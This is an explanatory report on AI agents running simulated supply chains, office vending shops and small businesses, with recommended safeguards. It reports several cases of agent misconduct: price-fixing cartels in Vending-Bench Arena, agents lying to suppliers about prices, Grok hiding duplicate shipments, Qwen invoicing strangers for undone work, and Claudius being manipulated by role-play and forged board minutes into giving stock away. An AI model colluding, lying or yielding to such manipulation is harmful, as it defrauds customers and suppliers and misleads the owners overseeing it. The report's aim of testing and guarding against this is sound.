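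One reason is that the wrong firms stocked up. The retailer and wholesaler do not receive goods through the port, but in three of the four chains they ordered clearly more than usual. This drains the importer's stock just before the importer loses its supply. The formula also does badly if every firm applies it. Covering the whole expected shortage at all four firms raised the average cost by 63, while covering it only at the importer changed the average cost by less than 1.

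The size of the reaction does not explain why Sonnet lost so much more than Opus. Sonnet's agents largely ignored stock already on order, the same mistake human players make, and kept ordering while the port was closed, even though those orders could not arrive until it reopened. When the typhoon hit as forecast, the importer's backlog was three times what it would have been without a warning.

In normal weather, all four models' orders varied less than customer demand, so there was no bullwhip effect, unlike with the older models that Jiang and colleagues tested. But the chains run by the four models cost 4 to 77 per cent more than the one run by the formula, mainly because the two most expensive ones held too much stock. A company that measured only the variation in its orders would have missed the extra cost.

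The study used only ten demand patterns, too few to detect small effects. It ran the models with low reasoning effort and a single wording of the instructions, and the formula's target stocks had been tuned for this kind of demand. However, a company with sales records can also tune a formula, and the formula costs almost nothing to run.

The results suggest that a model could extract the probability and dates from the storm warning, and a formula could then set the extra order. A simple check before write-back could also verify that an extra order will arrive before the port closes. That would have flagged many of the storm orders that Sonnet's importer placed too late to help.

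### Why AI teams cost 2.6 times as much in another test

Happily Labs (2026), in *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*, reached the opposite conclusion from Long's team. Over 32 weeks, its AI teams had an average cost of 4,709, compared with 1,814 for its human teams. One AI-run factory ordered 80 units in a single week, although customers never bought more than 8. Happily sells software that measures how information moves between employees, so it has an interest in showing that people coordinate better than AI agents.

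| | Long's team | Happily Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Model making the orders | GPT-5 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen and others | An unnamed small, fast model |
| AI games | 30 per model in the main test | 4 |
| Human teams | 12 student teams | 2 teams, some members experienced |
| Length | 20 or 25 weeks | 32 weeks for the comparison |
| Weekly cost of stock and of waiting orders | 0.50 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
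| Remedies tested | Caps, shared data, voting, training | None |

Claude Opus 4.8, named in the article's opening paragraph, only designed and ran the experiment. The smaller model placed the orders, with a simple prompt and no memory of its strategy from one week to the next. Without that memory, an agent can easily order again for a shortage that earlier orders will fill. The agents placing the orders saw only their own firm's figures. Happily Labs also argues that the AI had more information than the people because it had read the game's source code, but the model that read the code was Opus.

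Differences between the human players probably explain more of the disagreement than differences between the AI agents. Happily charged twice as much as the student games for stock and for waiting orders, so halving its figures makes the costs roughly comparable. After halving, its AI teams' costs were about 2,350 over 32 weeks, close to GPT-5 mini's 2,142 over 20 weeks, and its human teams' costs were about 907. Only three of the 12 student teams had lower costs than those human teams, even though the student games were 12 weeks shorter. The comparison is only approximate because the two games may differ in other rules, such as delays.

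Experience may explain the good human results. Fu and Gonzalez found in two experiments that people improve significantly at the beer game with repeated practice. Happily Labs acknowledges that its players were experienced and that it ran few games. Its result is best read as evidence that a small model with a simple prompt loses to two good human teams. Long's team shows that a well-chosen model with a spending limit beats students, most of whom were probably new to the game. Neither test included company planners who order stock for a living.

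### What a simulated chain can show

A simulation can repeat the same 25 weeks as often as necessary, which no real company can do. If an agent's orders differ between runs with identical customers, prices and deliveries, the agent must be the cause. Simulations are also a cheap way to compare an agent with a formula and to find out how tight a spending limit should be.

Simulations can also uncover faults in the software around the model. In Amar's first round of games, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls failed because the output was cut off, and the software recorded each one as an order for zero units. A real shop with this fault would slowly run out of hoses while its records showed decisions not to buy any. Failing closed, which means blocking the order when a call fails, does not solve this because the shop still orders nothing. The software needs to alert someone or use a simple formula until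 the model works again.

The costs in these games do not predict what an agent would cost or save a real company. The beer game has one product, one supplier for each firm and, usually, a factory that can make any amount. Beer does not spoil, and suppliers do not check whether an order for 80 cases is a typing error. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* (Cohen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordering policies must also reflect service targets, practical constraints and how much risk the company will accept. Managers have to check whether a model's assumptions still fit. The results also provide little evidence about systems such as Alibaba's, which uses a specially trained network and a fixed formula to order stock instead of a general language model.

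The models' training data may also have included material about the game. Textbooks have taught its lessons for decades, and Long's team told the agent in its prompt that it was playing the "Beer Distribution Game". A model might do well partly because its training data included the advice that players should not panic. Joo and colleagues left the name out of their prompts for this reason.

In most of these tests, the same model runs all four firms, whereas a real company usually controls only one or two links in the chain. A company cannot make its suppliers adopt a budget cap, but it can measure how consistent its own agent is. The hardware chain could run its agent 30 times in shadow mode on Monday's hose data. If the proposed orders range from 190 to 210, the agent is consistent, though its orders may still be wrong. If they range from 80 to 500, a planner should review the order before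 it goes to the supplier.

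## AI agents that run small shops

In spring 2025, Anthropic set up a small shop in its San Francisco office. A Claude model ran it for about a month and lost money, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. Customers asked for discounts, and some goods sold for less than they cost, neither of which can happen in the beer game.

### Tungsten cubes below cost

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat app. It could also search the web, keep notes and send emails, which went only to Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and secretly played the wholesalers. The agent was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if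 its balance fell below zero.

The agent kept track of its stock and reordered products that ran low. It was much worse at pricing and payments.

| Error | What might have caught it |
|---|---|
| It quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost | A rule that blocks any price below cost |
| It told customers to pay into an account that did not exist | Payment details from a fixed setting that the model cannot change |
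| It raised only one price because of high demand, from $2.50 to $2.95 | An alert when a product keeps selling out |
| It did not take up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online | A person who reads unusual requests |
| It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a refrigerator where the same drink was free | Probably nothing automatic: a customer pointed it out, and the agent carried on |

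The agent's steepest loss came from metal cubes. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others wanted one too, so the agent bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

The agent also gave Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, although they made up about 99 per cent of its customers. On a drink that costs a shop $2 and sells for $3, the discount cuts the profit from $1 to 25 cents. When an employee questioned the policy, the agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

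On 31 March the agent invented a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. The invented conversation is more worrying for a business than the promise, because an agent can act on an agreement that nobody made.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5) and more shops, including one each in New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare.

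| Change | Purpose | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Required checks | Look up prices and delivery times before quoting them | Among the most effective changes |
| Web browser and research tools | Compare suppliers | Helped a lot |
| Purchase cost shown for every item in stock | Avoid selling at a loss | No separate verdict |
| Customer database, payment links and reminders | Track orders and collect payment before buying | No separate verdict |
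| Stricter instructions | Stop unwise discounts | Helped |
| Clothius, an agent for custom T-shirts and other merchandise | Let Claudius concentrate on food and drink | Worked well |
| Seymour Cash, a supervising agent | Set targets and approve financial decisions | Little help, possibly harmful |

The required checks led to higher prices and later delivery dates, but both were more realistic. The checks were instructions in the prompt, so they depended on the model following them.

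Anthropic upgraded the model while making these changes, so its verdicts on them are informed opinions rather than measurements. Anthropic also says that its staff, who were the customers, had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which would probably have reduced the discounts even with the old software.

### A supervisor with the same blind spots

Seymour Cash told Claudius that it had to approve all financial decisions and that every price had to give a margin of at least 50 per cent. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of items given away fell by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

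A 25 per cent discount on a $3 drink costs a shop 75 cents, while a full refund costs it $3. If the shop cuts its discounts from 100 to 20 but its refunds rise from 10 to 30, it loses the $60 it saved. Anthropic concedes that the business may have started to make money despite its chief executive.

Both agents ran on the same model, so they tended to miss the same things. An employee suggested a contract that fixed the January price of a large amount of onions. Cash proposed terms for 400 pounds, and the two agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

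A second model can still be a useful check. The automatic check in Claude Code blocked 89 per cent of planted dangerous commands, but it had a much narrower job than Cash. Cash had sales targets and chatted with the agent it supervised, sometimes all night, on topics that included "eternal transcendence". A supervising agent would probably do better if it received only the proposed action and the shop's records, without the other agent's arguments.

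### Free snacks for the newsroom

In mid-November 2025 the Wall Street Journal let Claudius run a machine in its newsroom for three weeks. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked it, describes what happened in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted. The machine had no sensors or locks, so the shop relied on customers to pay honestly.

The first version ran on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It kept to its rules while only a handful of people could talk to it, until Stern opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. One reporter spent more than 140 messages convincing the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Another journalist accused it of breaking a fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging, so it set every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and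 some wine, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

After a week, Anthropic replaced it with a version that ran on Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour Cash as its supervisor. This version refused price cuts for a while. The first reporter then showed Claudius a forged company document and forged board minutes that suspended Cash's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Cash, who accepted the decision after some discussion, and everything was free again.

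Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the growing number of messages may have made the agent lose track of its goals. The model also had fewer safeguards than the models Anthropic's customers use. Better memory might have helped, but even an agent with perfect memory could still accept a forged document as real.

### Why persuasion is different from bad arithmetic

A company can estimate how often an agent miscalculates and give it better tools. Showing Claudius what it had paid for each item made it easier for Claudius to avoid selling at a loss. But cost records don't help once the agent accepts a reason to ignore them. Claudius didn't miscalculate when it set all prices to zero, because zero was the correct price under the rule the journalist had invented.

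The error rate also depends on the customers. Suppose each attempt to trick an agent has a 1 per cent chance of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts works is

**1 − 0.99ⁿ**

With 70 attempts that is about 51 per cent, and with 140 it is 76 per cent. In practice the attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures and tell their colleagues what worked. An agent can therefore handle a thousand ordinary sales without a mistake and still give away its stock when somebody tries hard to make it do so. The journalists created new pricing errors, whereas the owners who sold to Zillow only picked out existing ones.

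Some limits hold whatever the agent believes:

- The checkout software refuses any price below cost, using a cost that the agent can't edit.
- Discounts, refunds and store credits count towards one weekly limit, so the agent can't replace one with another.
- The agent can order a special item only after the customer has paid for it, and other purchases have a spending cap.
- Only the owner's account can change the shop's rules, so a message or a PDF from a customer has no effect on them.

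A price floor would have kept the newsroom's prices above zero after both the fake rule and the fake board meeting, although people could still have taken snacks without paying. The limit on refunds matters because a price floor alone is easy to get around. If the hardware chain buys a hose for $25, sells it for $40 and later refunds $20, it loses $5 even though the floor allowed the sale price.

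Anthropic used a limit of this kind in the second phase at its own offices, where Claudius had no access to a payment system and had to go to a person before every purchase. None of these limits can be used to decide whether a free PlayStation is good marketing, so a person has to approve such exceptions, and that person should not rely on the customer's documents either.

### Shops and online businesses in 2026

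By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In April 2026 it opened two businesses to the public, a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco.

An agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini, manages the café, and people make the coffee. According to Associated Press figures cited in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Mona spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and took in $5,700 in sales in the first few weeks. It arranged the electricity and the permits for outdoor seating without trouble. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and on some days it ordered the bread too late for sandwiches. Andon Labs attributes these mistakes to old orders dropping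 out of the text the model can process at once. A pre-execution check that looks up earlier orders in the system of record would not have this problem.

Three days later, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) was much more positive. Some of the early spending went on setting up the café, so a few weeks of accounts are weak evidence of whether it can survive.

At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna uses Claude models to manage human staff. In August it decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Luna had forgotten the policy it had written, according to Stan (2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Barmann (2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired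 Its First Human*) sees no clear purpose in the shop except to advertise Andon Labs. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

Agents have also started online businesses. For Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave each of seven models $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. The agents earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that the email providers blocked it. It still had permission to send invoices, and then used the payment service Stripe to bill strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The researchers cancelled the invoices.

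Andon Labs set stricter rules for a similar test that began on 30 November 2026. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The agents could not contact strangers to make sales and had to offer easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money. The table adds up the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

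| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little. It sold nothing, and an agent that closed all five businesses on the first morning would have beaten it. Few human founders make a profit in 77 hours either, so the test is better evidence of how the agents behave than of their business sense.

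### Scores on Vending-Bench

Andon Labs can test models more systematically in a simulation called Vending-Bench. In early 2025, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because the model forgot orders or misread delivery schedules. In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, paying a fee of $2 a day. Some suppliers try to overcharge it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The agent's score is the money in its account at the end.

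These were the average results for some of the leading models on 24 September 2026, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best model earned about a quarter of that. Small gaps between models mean little, because identical runs produce different results here too. The leaderboard gives Opus 5's average a margin of $2,094 either way.

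### Price agreements and invented quotes

In a second version of the test, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each gets its own score. In a July game, three agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other two to charge at least $2.15 and then charged $2.14 itself, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) summarises. TechFeed reports that Sol won with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

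Agents have varied greatly in how often they fix prices, even between models from one company. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 formed cartels in 4 of 12 runs of other business simulations, and the later Claude Fable 5 did so in 9 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. The next model, Opus 5, proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude in its five games. A company therefore has to retest a pricing agent after upgrading its model.

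The instructions for the solo test tell the agent that its primary goal is to maximise profit and that Andon Labs will judge it "solely on your bank account balance". These instructions encourage cutting corners, although many sales managers receive similar ones from their employers. Some of the agents also seemed to recognise that the test was a simulation. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It also reasoned that it could skip a payment to a customer because customers were part of the simulation. An agent might behave better when it believes its customers are real, but Qwen sent its invoices to real people.

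Opus 5.5 did not fix prices, but it lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused. The rival matched the false price. This would save $350 on 1,000 cans, and the company's accounts would make the saving look like the result of good negotiation.

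GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 recorded a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments, and it refused most refunds. But GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest score, so a good result did not require dishonesty.

A price floor or spending cap cannot stop an agent from lying in an email. Before an email goes out, software could compare any price the agent claims to be paying with the purchase records. That would catch an agent that claims to pay $1.00 when the records show $1.35, but not one that invents a quote from a supplier the company has never used. The software could block invented quotes too by requiring a stored copy of every quote the agent mentions.

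### From an office refrigerator to a large company

One can infer almost nothing about large companies from the amounts of money in these trials. A few hundred dollars' worth of metal cubes can ruin a month's accounts for a shop the size of a refrigerator but would hardly affect a large retailer's. Anthropic also compared Claudius with what it would expect of a human manager, not with an actual manager who had the same customers.

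Anthropic's staff and the journalists tried to break the agent for fun, which most customers would not do. But they also helped it. An employee stopped the onion contract, and others pointed out pricing mistakes. A large company's customers have no reason to help its agent, and a supplier negotiating a $500,000 contract has a much stronger reason to mislead it than a journalist who wants free snacks. People will probably try to trick a company's agent less often than they did in the newsroom trial, but some will probably try at least as hard.

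The shops also let one agent, Claudius, talk to customers, set their prices, grant refunds and choose what to buy. Most large companies divide these jobs between departments, partly to prevent fraud, and they can divide them between programs too. If the agent that talks to customers can only pass on discount requests, a customer who deceives it must still get past another check. The forged minutes got past such a check because Claudius repeated the story to a supervisor that could not verify it independently.

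Newer models may well resist such tricks better than those of 2025. A company can test its own agent fairly cheaply. The hardware chain could invite 70 employees to spend a week trying to buy hoses for less than $25 from a test version of its sales agent, and pay $100 for every method that works. Whenever it changes the model, it should repeat the test with the employees who succeeded.
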